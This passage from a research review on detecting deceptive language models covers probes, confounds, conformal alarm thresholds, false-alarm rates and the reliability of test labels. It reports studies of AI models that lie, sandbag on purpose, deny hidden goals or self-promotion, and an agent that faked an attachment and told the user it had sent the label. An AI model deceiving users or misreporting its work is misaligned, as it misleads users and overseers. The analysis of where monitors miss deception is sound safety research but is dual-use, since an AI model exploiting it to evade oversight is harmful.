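However, comparing 0.983 with the earlier 0.485 exaggerates the benefit of training on varied styles, because the second experiment used a different layer of the 27B model. At that layer, the probe trained without extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, so varied training raised the score by 0.062. Most of the improvement came with the change of layer. Varied training still recovered about three quarters of the loss that remained in each model. A label-free detector might also gain from a trusted set with many styles, but that set would make more unusual activations count as normal. The style-trained probes still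 learned from instructions to lie, so they may only have become better at recognising those instructions.

### Two separate claims about entropy

If lying takes effort, deceptive answers might have higher entropy, and probes might be detecting that entropy. Kumar used the logit lens to measure entropy at the layer where each probe worked best. The table gives the difference in entropy between deceptive and honest answers, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that deceptive answers had higher entropy.

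| Kind of deception | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | +0.04 | +0.47 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Role-play | +0.11 | +0.14 | −0.04 | +0.34 |
| Contradicted beliefs | −0.98 | −0.61 | +0.34 | −0.67 |

Five of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Of the other seven, three are positive and four negative. The largest, −0.98, would give an AUROC of about 0.76 if scores were normally distributed and the detector's builder knew that low entropy indicated deception. Assuming the opposite would give 0.24. The direction changes with both the model and the kind of deception, so entropy measured at this point is not a usable general detector without labels.

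The correlation between probe scores and entropy was at most 0.454 in absolute value. When Kumar removed the part of the activations that varied linearly with entropy, the AUROC fell by at most 0.004, so the probes must have been using other information.

This second result doesn't show how well entropy itself would work, because a detector can succeed without using entropy even if entropy is also a useful signal. It also doesn't settle whether lying takes effort, since entropy at the end of an answer is only one possible sign of effort, and Dombrowski and Corlouer found their effect just before the answer.

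### Separating truth from what usually comes with it

Better test data can break the link between honesty and the prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The characters gave false answers, so the system prompt alone revealed which answers were false. To remove this clue, they put the true and false answers under the same character's prompt and scored them again. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly when the prompts matched.

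The researchers count a false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the answer suits the character. But playing a flat-earther in an openly agreed game wouldn't normally deceive anyone. Still, using the same prompt for true and false answers is a useful control for any detector, because only the answer varies. The drawback is that the researchers supplied the true answers, which the model wouldn't normally have written under the character's prompt.

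von Klinski and colleagues also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- A scoring rule in the prompt rewards wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one.
- The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

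Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these three tests. A new probe, trained partly on true answers that broke instructions, passed all three.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used follow-up questions for a similar purpose. After an honest or deceptive answer, the user asks whether that answer was accurate, and the model replies honestly or falsely. All four combinations occur, so a deceptive earlier answer doesn't reveal whether the last reply is a lie. They also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages.

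In one of their tests, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, which was a lie for only one of them. A probe trained on labelled examples separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. Because the text was identical, wording can't explain the result, but the activations came from differently trained models, which might differ in other ways. In another test, they compared a single model's true hidden goal with goals it didn't have, and the AUROC reached 0.997.

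### A procedure for testing a score

Someone building a detector can combine these ideas into a series of checks. All of them require some way of knowing what the model knew, but several need no examples of deception because they measure how often the detector flags honest answers.

1. Use the same questions in the honest and deceptive conditions, under the same system prompt if possible. If the gap disappears, it came from the questions or the prompt.
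2. Match the length of the prompts and answers, using filler as varied as the text it replaces. *Rift*'s repeated "Note:" tokens matched length but not variety.
3. Score honest answers to hard questions. These should include problems that take many steps as well as facts the model barely remembers, since the two may affect a score differently.
4. Score honest role-play, in which a character gives the correct answer. A high score here means that the detector is responding to the role.
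5. Score wrong answers from a model that doesn't know the truth, with the same trigger words or instructions as the lies. If they score as high as lies, the detector is responding to error or doubt.
6. Repeat the comparison in styles, topics and kinds of deception that played no part in building the score.

The layer, direction and threshold should stay fixed during these checks, because retraining can change the results. Jayabahu trained a new probe on honest examples for each of 14 prompts, and the probes' scores on deceptive examples ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe kept unchanged across all the prompts never scored below 0.875, so the large differences came mostly from retraining.

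### How much of the gap comes from difficulty

Suppose a complexity score has these average values, which are invented:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Lie | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Lies on hard questions score 2.5 and honest answers to easy questions score 1.0, a gap of 1.5. But honest answers to hard questions score 1.8, so difficulty accounts for 0.8 of the gap and lying for only 0.7.

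If scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same detector gives an AUROC of about 0.98 when the lies are hard and the honest answers easy, and about 0.84 when both are equally difficult. When the lies are easy and the honest answers hard, the AUROC falls to about 0.44, because the honest answers score slightly higher on average.

The builder could correct for difficulty by subtracting the average honest score at the same level from each answer's score. Lies would then average 0.7 and honest answers 0 at both levels. This works because lying raises the score by the same amount on easy and hard questions. If hard lies averaged 3.0 instead, lying would add 0.7 on easy questions and 1.2 on hard ones, and the builder would need to interpret the corrected scores separately at each level.

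The correction also needs a measure of difficulty that deception can't distort. If the builder used the model's own error rate, a model that failed easy questions on purpose would make them look hard, and the correction would subtract part of the signal. Using another model's error rate would avoid this, but the same question might not be equally difficult for both models.

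## Setting an alarm threshold and counting false alarms

Even if a score still separates lies from honest answers after these checks, it only ranks outputs. To turn the ranking into an alarm, the builder has to choose a threshold and, without labels, has to do so before seeing how deceptive outputs score.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all false positive rates, including rates too high for any monitoring team to tolerate. Suppose 5% of honest outputs, perhaps those on the hardest problems, score above every deceptive output, and the other 95% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold with a false positive rate below 5% catches no deception.

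In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tried to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool result it had just read. One probe, trained with labels, had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. Gao then set a threshold meant to raise false alarms on at most 5% of tasks, with ten attempts at each task. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks on which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

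A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how much a detector catches. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what it would normally refuse. Against one attack on Llama-2, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 caught 11.4% of the prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. A builder with no examples of the attack couldn't have known that accepting 2.2 percentage points more false positives would make this difference.

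### Setting the threshold from trusted data

The builder can set a threshold by scoring trusted examples that were not used to build the detector. The simplest choice is a percentile of those scores. With 999 trusted examples and a target of 1% false positives, the builder puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score and flags any new output above it.

A conformal p-value expresses the same rule as a probability:

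p = (1 + number of trusted scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of trusted examples. If 4 of the 999 score at least as high as the new output, then p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new output itself. If that output is honest and resembles the trusted examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. Flagging outputs with p ≤ 0.01 therefore gives an average false positive rate of at most 1%.

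*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that this guarantee hardly depends on which score the builder uses. Even a useless score keeps false alarms within the limit, though it won't catch much deception. A p-value of 0.005 means that about 0.5% of honest outputs would score this high. It isn't the chance that this particular output is honest, which also depends on how common deception is.

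The guarantee is also an average over all the trusted sets the builder might have collected, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. The builder has only one, and the threshold it gives may produce more false alarms than the average. With 999 examples and the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the true false positive rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

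Gao uses a stricter rule that keeps the true rate below the limit with 95% confidence. For 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold moves up to the fifth-highest score. With fewer examples, the builder may have to use the highest score of all, and even that works only if

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α),

where α is the limit. This requires 59 examples for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent using business software, only 23 independent examples were available. That was too few even for a limit of 10%, so Gao set no threshold.

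Deceptive outputs in the trusted set raise the threshold. If five of the ten highest-scoring outputs are deceptive, only about 0.5% of honest outputs will trigger an alarm, and later deceptive outputs will be more likely to go undetected.

### When new outputs differ from the trusted ones

Both rules require new honest outputs to come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If users start asking harder questions, or the developer changes the system prompt, honest scores can rise while the threshold stays the same.

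*MEMSAD* (2026), which describes an anomaly detector for the stored memories of AI agents, shows how much the false alarm rate can depend on the data used to set the threshold. For one kind of attack, the detector wrongly flagged 13.8% of harmless entries when the threshold was set using queries on the same subject, and 97.4% when it was set using queries on unrelated subjects. The AUROC was 0.914 both times, because changing the threshold didn't change how the detector ranked the entries.

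Tehabsim and colleagues found a smaller effect under more ordinary conditions. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One of their detectors, windowed perplexity, needs no examples of attacks because it measures how low a probability the model assigns to stretches of the prompt. Its false positive rate on the real prompts was between 12.2% and 17.4%, depending on the model. For a detector that compares prompts with known harmless and malicious ones, the rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. The small number of Dolly prompts (200) didn't cause the gap, since thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave fewer false alarms.

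Gao found a similar failure between two sets of tasks from the same benchmark. A threshold based on 100 tasks should have kept the false alarm rate to 10%, but one of the activation monitors raised false alarms on 14 of 75 new tasks, or 18.7%. If the two sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of that many false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

One remedy is to set the threshold on recent real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this, false positive rates returned to about 5%, but detection fell. For windowed perplexity on Llama-2, the average share of attacks caught dropped from 34.3% to 25.2%, because some of the earlier detections had depended on a threshold that was too low for real users. Real traffic is also a problem for a deception detector because nobody has verified that it is free of deception.

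A builder can also set separate thresholds for different kinds of task, such as arithmetic and conversation, to compare hard problems only with other hard problems. Each kind of task then needs enough trusted examples of its own.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a monitor scores a million outputs, of which 100 are deceptive. It catches 70% of the deceptive outputs and has a false positive rate of 1%. It therefore raises 70 true alarms and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.7% of its 10,069 alarms are correct.

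For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could raise only 70 false alarms, which is a false positive rate of about 0.007%. By Gao's formula, confirming such a rate with 95% confidence takes roughly 43,000 trusted examples with no alarms. A conformal p-value can't get that low with fewer than about 14,300 trusted examples, because its smallest possible value with n trusted examples is 1/(n + 1).

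This calculation also assumes that the monitor still catches 70% of deceptive outputs after the builder raises the threshold. If honest and deceptive scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector that catches 70% at a 1% false positive rate has an AUROC of about 0.98. At a false positive rate of 0.007%, the same detector catches only 17%. Those 17 detections come with 70 false alarms, so the builder has to raise the threshold again to make half the alarms correct, and the monitor then catches about 7 of the 100 deceptive outputs.

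The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common deception is. If 10% of the outputs were deceptive, the original monitor would raise 70,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be correct. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put nine models under pressure during everyday office and shopping tasks. Among runs with a clear verdict, an automated auditor found misleading reports in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none for Claude Opus 5. These tasks were designed to provoke deception, so the rates don't carry over to normal use, but they show that the share of correct alarms could differ greatly between two models monitored in the same way.

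### Several detectors and repeated checks

A second detector can reduce or increase false alarms, depending on how the builder combines the two. The table continues the example of a million outputs, with two detectors that each catch 70% of the deceptive outputs at a false positive rate of 1%. It assumes their detections are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
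|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 70 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| Either detector, false alarms independent | 91 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Both detectors, false alarms independent | 49 | 100 | 33% |
| Both detectors, half of the false alarms shared | 49 | 5,000 | 1.0% |

Requiring both detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their mistakes are unrelated, but does little if the same honest outputs trigger both. For example, difficult problems might trigger both a detector that measures distance from the trusted set and one that measures uncertainty. The builder can check for this overlap without deceptive examples by counting how many trusted outputs trigger both detectors.

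Repeated checks add up in the same way as an either-or rule. If a monitor checks an honest conversation k times with a false positive rate of r per check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

Ten checks at 5% give 40.1%. If the checks aren't independent, the chance can lie anywhere between 5% and 50%.

Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on labelled examples of false claims by agents. The probe read the activations of a separate model as it processed the agents' transcripts, and its AUROC was 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs when 1% of neutral turns triggered an alarm, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so if turns were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn would mean false alarms in about 15% of honest runs.

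But if the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts suggest, the true share of honest runs flagged must be below 15%, because a detector that flagged 15% of honest runs and only 18.9% of deceptive ones couldn't have an AUROC above 0.88. The false alarms probably cluster in a few runs. An operator would need to know the false alarm rate per run, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

It is safer to set the threshold for the whole unit that will be reviewed. The builder takes the highest score in each trusted conversation, across all turns and detectors, and applies the percentile to those maxima. If the detectors use different scales, the builder must first convert their scores to a common one. Each conversation then counts as one trusted example, however many turns it contains.

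When a batch of outputs is available, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the share of alarms that are false instead of the share of honest outputs flagged. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k outputs. Here q is the acceptable share of alarms that are false. With a million outputs and q = 0.5, flagging 140 requires p-values no higher than 140 × 0.5/1,000,000 = 0.00007. This is the same 0.007% as before, so the procedure still needs a large trusted set.

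All the p-values depend on the same trusted examples, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats as the main difficulty in testing many outputs. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average. But Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, gives too many false alarms. If the batch is three times the size of a large trusted set, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a 20.5% rate. An unlucky trusted set makes many honest outputs look slightly unusual at once, and Fisher's method adds up those small errors.

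### Measured false positives

The best-known false positive figure for a deception detector comes from a supervised probe. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained the probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and applied it to Llama-3.3-70B. They set the threshold on ordinary chats from the Alpaca dataset and reported that the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%.

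Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores, pooled from all the chats. With the corrected threshold, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

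The corrected threshold must have been higher, even though single tokens usually vary more than averages do, probably because pooling gives short responses very little weight. For example, if 98 chats have 200 low-scoring tokens each and 2 chats have 5 high-scoring tokens each, the high scores make up 0.05% of the tokens. The 99th percentile of the tokens is therefore low, and both short chats exceed it. The threshold then flags at least 2% of the chats instead of the intended 1%.

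*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a third figure. Its reproduction of the probe caught 86.7% of deceptive responses in the role-playing set at a 1% false positive rate, with the threshold set on 1,000 Alpaca chats. At that rate, about ten of the chats determine the threshold, so moderate disagreement between reproductions is to be expected even if the code is correct.

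A false alarm rate of 1% on ordinary chats also does not apply to honest answers in general. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that their probe scored ordinary chats much lower than honest responses in scenarios related to deception, and they suggest that it may partly detect text about deception. The probe responded to honest confessions, in which the model admitted having deceived someone earlier, and to at least one plainly honest answer for no obvious reason. In some other cases, the scores of individual tokens looked sensible but averaging them led to the wrong classification.

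False alarms may therefore be most common in the conversations an overseer most wants to monitor. *Censored LLMs* also tested probes on questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, where Qwen models often give false answers. The probe for Qwen3-32B flagged 43.0% of the truthful answers, while the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 3.2%.

No study seems to have published a false positive rate for a label-free deception detector on ordinary user traffic. Johnston and colleagues reported AUROC for their quirky models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* also reports AUROC for language models, but uses labels to choose the threshold in its image experiments. *Rift* picks the lie from a pair, so it never sets a threshold for a single answer. Chaudhary and Barez reported false positive rates, but only for the normal examples in their own backdoor tests.

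Supervised work often has the same gap. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports AUROC and the share of lies caught at the default probability threshold of 0.5, and leaves strict limits on false positives to future work. The windowed perplexity figures of 12.2% to 17.4% are the closest available guide to how a label-free threshold behaves with real users, but they concern jailbreaks, not deception.

### What to do with an alarm

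In the example of a million outputs, blocking every flagged output would stop 143 honest outputs for each deceptive one. An alarm with so many false positives can only justify responses that do little harm when the output is honest, such as saving the transcript or running a further check.

A common arrangement is to score every output with a fast detector and run a slower one only on the outputs it flags. Suppose the slower detector also flags 80% of the 70 true alarms and 2% of the 9,999 false ones. That leaves 56 true alarms and 200 false ones, so 22% of the remaining alarms are correct. If the slower detector takes 12 seconds per output, as functional attribution did with Gemma 2 2B, it needs about 34 hours for the 10,069 flagged outputs, compared with 139 days for all one million.

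The builder has to measure the 2% in this example on honest outputs that the first detector flags. These outputs were selected for being unusual, so a check that works well on average may do much worse on them. If the first detector has a false positive rate of 1%, the builder needs about 100,000 trusted outputs to collect 1,000 flagged honest outputs. The second check also can't catch the 30 deceptive outputs that the first detector missed. If the second check is accurate enough, it may be worth lowering the first detector's threshold to send it more outputs.

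The second check should use different evidence from the first. If a high score might reflect a difficult problem, a second measure of uncertainty may only confirm the difficulty. Comparing the model's report with a log of its actions is more informative. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview also switched evidence between stages, from internal features to transcripts.

People can review only a small share of the alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing the 10,069 alarms from the single detector would take 839 hours. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* warns that many false alarms can tire reviewers and make them distrust the system. Every alarm that the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging monitor raised on real transcripts was false. A team with a fixed amount of time can instead review the highest-scoring outputs each day, though the false positive rate will then change with the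 traffic.

A reviewer can establish only what the records support. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to forward an email with a return label attached. The attachment was unreadable, so the agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. A reviewer with the log can confirm that the report was false and that the agent had seen the error before making it. Their auditor is strict about this timing. If the agent runs code in one turn, the auditor treats the result as known to the agent only from the next turn.

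The log doesn't establish why the agent wrote the false report, and the auditor doesn't judge intent. Some of the reports it calls deceptive may therefore be honest errors, for example if the agent lost track of which steps had failed. Even without judging intent, the auditor reached no clear verdict on 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 477 runs, some of which may have been technical failures. A reviewer may have nothing to check an answer against if there is no log behind it, as with an opinion or an estimate. Asking the model helps little, because models sometimes confess to things they haven't done.

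Reviewers should be able to record a case as unresolved, separately from confirmed deception and honest error. If they had to choose between deception and error, the measured share of correct alarms would partly reflect their guesses. Unresolved outputs also shouldn't go into the trusted set.

Reviewers who read only flagged outputs won't see the deception that the detector missed. In the example, 30 of the 989,931 unflagged outputs are deceptive, so reviewers reading unflagged outputs at random would find about one in every 33,000, assuming they recognised the deception.

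## Testing a detector when the truth about deception is uncertain

Reviewing random outputs from a deployed model turns up too little deception to measure how much a detector misses. Even a detector built without labels therefore needs a test set of outputs already labelled as deceptive or not. Researchers mostly get these labels from cases that stand in for the deception they worry about.

### What each stand-in leaves out

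| Test setting | What the tester can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | Whether the prompt contains the trigger | Evidence that the model knows it is misleading anyone |
| Faulty-rule models | Which rule the prompt calls for | An aim to mislead |
| Instructed lies | What the model answers without the instruction | A reason of the model's own for lying |
| Trained model organisms | What behaviour the training taught | Lies that arise without such training, and often proof of the hidden belief |
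| Deception under pressure | What incentive the scenario offers | Assurance that the model takes the scenario as real |
| Censored models | Whether an answer is false | Proof that the model believes otherwise as it answers |

The settings with the most reliable labels tend to be the least like strategic deception. In a backdoor test, a tester can label each prompt by searching it for the trigger word, but a model can react to that word without representing anyone's beliefs. Functional attribution scores near-perfectly on backdoors, so it can find a separately trained mechanism, which may or may not resemble a lie.

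Testers can use pressure to give a model a reason to deceive without telling it to. In a widely used insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it isn't allowed to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. But the scenario also gives the model an elaborate role, and Smith and colleagues doubt that we can tell whether the model is really trying to fool the boss or just playing the part.

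Models that censor political subjects are useful test cases because safety researchers didn't build them. They often answer a sensitive question falsely and sometimes answer the same question truthfully, so a detector can't infer the label from the question alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 such questions and kept only the answers that another model judged clearly deceptive or clearly truthful. Their supervised probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The judge could establish that an answer was false, but a model that has learned the official position as fact might give a false answer sincerely.

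### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that the shortage of reliable examples is the main obstacle to progress in detecting deception. Such examples are hard to identify partly because apparent deception can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. They want test sets to contain behaviour like the poker player's. To identify it, a tester has to change what the target of the apparent deception believes and see whether the model changes its behaviour to match.

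Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach when the President arrives to ask about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro insisted that the site was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering stare, as if writing fiction. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real.

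They also asked several Google models how likely prompts like these were to appear in real use. Every model except Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than system prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of whoever wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI safety researcher. The question may have made the model suspicious, so these answers don't show what it represented while playing the agent.

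A prompt can also change what a model believes, as it seems to have done when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and assume that it carries over to the one where the model lies. Asking the model again in the second conversation doesn't show whether it did, because a model that is keeping up a lie will give the same false answer as one whose belief has changed.

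### Five possible remedies

Smith and colleagues consider detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Falsehoods are easier to produce, and a detector for them could still expose deception if an overseer asked enough follow-up questions. For example, Mythos Preview's misleading interval contained no plain false statement, but if the model had denied seeing the answer, that would have been a false statement. The tester still has to know what the model believes and decide whether a character's lines in a story count as false statements.

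Another remedy is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models, which usually spell out a complicated deception before carrying it out. But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as "honest". A detector that responds only to words about deception would do well on such a test, then fail on a model that doesn't write down its plans.

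Researchers can also fine-tune a belief into a model, for example by training it on many invented documents that treat some claim as fact. They then have to check that the model adopted the belief, which is as hard as checking a belief it already had. Training the model to deny the belief makes the test more realistic but removes the most direct evidence that the model holds it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes the grammar of a translation.

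Deception by agents doing real tasks offers better evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its report. But real tasks also allow more innocent explanations for the contradiction, and current models may not deceive strategically in them. Detectors that work on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could confirm it without examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want that confirmation before halting a deployment because of an alarm.

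### Checking what trained models believe

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of trained model organisms with public weights and judged that none came with strong enough evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. In several cases the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Taylor and colleagues had written that their sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

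Even simple-looking labels can be wrong. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for lie detectors, includes multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology asked under harmful pressure. The benchmark counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless wordings. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and its answers differed from the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. This doesn't prove that the disputed lies were honest answers, but if all of them were, a perfect detector would catch only 66% of the labelled lies and have a balanced accuracy of 0.83.

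Cooney and colleagues therefore trained their own model organisms. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, generated about 2,000 questions, and had a Qwen model answer them under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the answers. The researchers then removed the prompt and fine-tuned Qwen on the answers, including the reasoning. They made seven kinds of organism using two versions of Qwen, but one combination didn't lie consistently enough, which left 13 models. Two kinds have a secret belief about the user's gender, and one deliberately does badly at maths when the questions are in English. The other four fabricate citations, promote themselves, flatter users who appear to be Anthropic researchers, or dodge requests that could harm animals.

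To check that the models held the hidden beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested the gender and maths models on unfamiliar tasks that drew on the belief without asking about it. The gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases when built on the older Qwen and 78% when built on the newer one. An earlier model from another team, trained to believe that its user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems. For the other four kinds, which make up seven of the 13 models, the reasoning filter was the only check.

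### Results on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues collected prompted lies from 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the models to keep up the lie if challenged. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

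The researchers tested four detectors. The older probe uses the model's activations during its answer, while their own probe uses its activations during its reply to "did you lie?". For the third detector, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer and classified the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which sees the answer and the reasoning but not the system prompt. The table gives medians for the three trained detectors and the reported overall figure for the judge.

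| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | – | 0.82 | – | – |

The judge's balanced accuracy on prompted lies was 0.97 and 0.95 for the two Qwen models the organisms came from, so it also did worse on the organisms, but its accuracy fell much less than that of the other detectors. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the same two models, so its accuracy may have fallen more than the medians show.

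On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better with more capable models. The rank correlation with a general capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that a more capable model always gave a better result. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi K2.6, which had the highest capability score but on which the "did you lie?" probe scored only 0.73. The judge's trend may also depend on which models write out their reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.87 on Qwen3-8B, which produces separate reasoning, but between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which don't. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B have similar capability scores. Nobody has shown that detection of trained lies improves with capability.

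Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector adds useful evidence to an audit, even if it responds only to something that often accompanies lying. The strong hope is that it supports a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable.

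A calculation shows how demanding the strong hope is. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or not have a hidden goal, and the detector is right 91% of the time whether or not the goal exists. If the model denies the goal and the detector raises no alarm, there is a 9% chance that the denial is a lie. At 65% accuracy, the chance is 35%. Asking more questions would help only to the extent that the detector's errors on them were independent.

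### Why the verification favoured the judge

To label a model's statement a lie, a team must show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. The team's test cases can therefore include only lies that its own methods can expose in some setting, and the detection rate on those cases does not measure how often the detector catches other lies.

Cooney and colleagues identified the lies by reading the models' reasoning, and their judge did the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tells 100 lies and the filter keeps the 60 that its reasoning reveals. If the judge catches 54 of those and would miss the other 40, its measured detection rate is 90%, but its rate across all the lies is only 54%. Cooney and colleagues say this selection partly explains the judge's result. The older probe had to work from the visible answer, where the researchers had trained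 the models to reveal nothing.

Cooney and colleagues also ask whether lies that several methods can expose tend to be easier for another method to detect. If so, requiring stronger proof of what the model believes would make the labels more reliable but the test less representative. They suggest three kinds of evidence: what the model says and does in other contexts, what its internals show, and how it came to hold the belief. None is enough alone. Confession is particularly weak evidence with Llama-3.3-70B, the base for many earlier organisms. Though not trained in any of the four AuditBench behaviours, it falsely confessed to each on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the Qwen models.

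A later disagreement over the maths organism shows how hard it is to tell whether the label or the detector is wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a probe to distinguish the organism's false denials from honest ones and obtained an AUROC of only 0.63. They argue that the probe may be right, because the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when an example of the hidden behaviour appeared earlier in the conversation.

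That result fits their explanation, but the example might also have made the lie easier to detect without changing the belief. They had kept only false denials that a monitor of the model's reasoning flagged as lies, so the reasoning and the probe gave conflicting evidence. A researcher who always trusted the probe in such conflicts could never discover that it had missed a lie.

They found a similar ambiguity in a model they trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. For business customers, a probe separated these denials from honest ones almost perfectly. When the system prompt said that the customer was on the free tier, where the model doesn't promote the provider, the probe caught only 2% of the denials at a false positive rate of 2%. The model may not represent itself as having the goal of promoting the provider in that role. If so, the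 same denial is a lie to a business customer but honest to a free-tier customer, and a single label for the whole model would be wrong.

### What the failure means for methods without labels

The detectors that failed on Cooney and colleagues' organisms had learned from labelled examples of prompted lies, so they depended on trained lies resembling prompted ones. A score that measures distance from trusted examples doesn't depend on that resemblance, so it wouldn't necessarily fail on these organisms too.

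There is also good evidence that the activations contained a signal the earlier probes missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts. All four types of probe combined several layers, and two also used many tokens. They were tested on eight models: seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and the cloud-provider model. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models.

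But those probes needed many labels to find the signal. An anomaly score has no labels to show which of thousands of directions matters, and a difference that simpler probes missed could be small compared with ordinary variation in topic and wording. Success with a large supervised probe therefore shows that detection is possible in principle, but it is only weak evidence that an unsupervised score would work.

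The failure of thresholds taken from ordinary chats is more directly relevant, because a label-free detector must similarly set its threshold from trusted data. It could also rank lies above honest responses reasonably well and still catch almost none of them.

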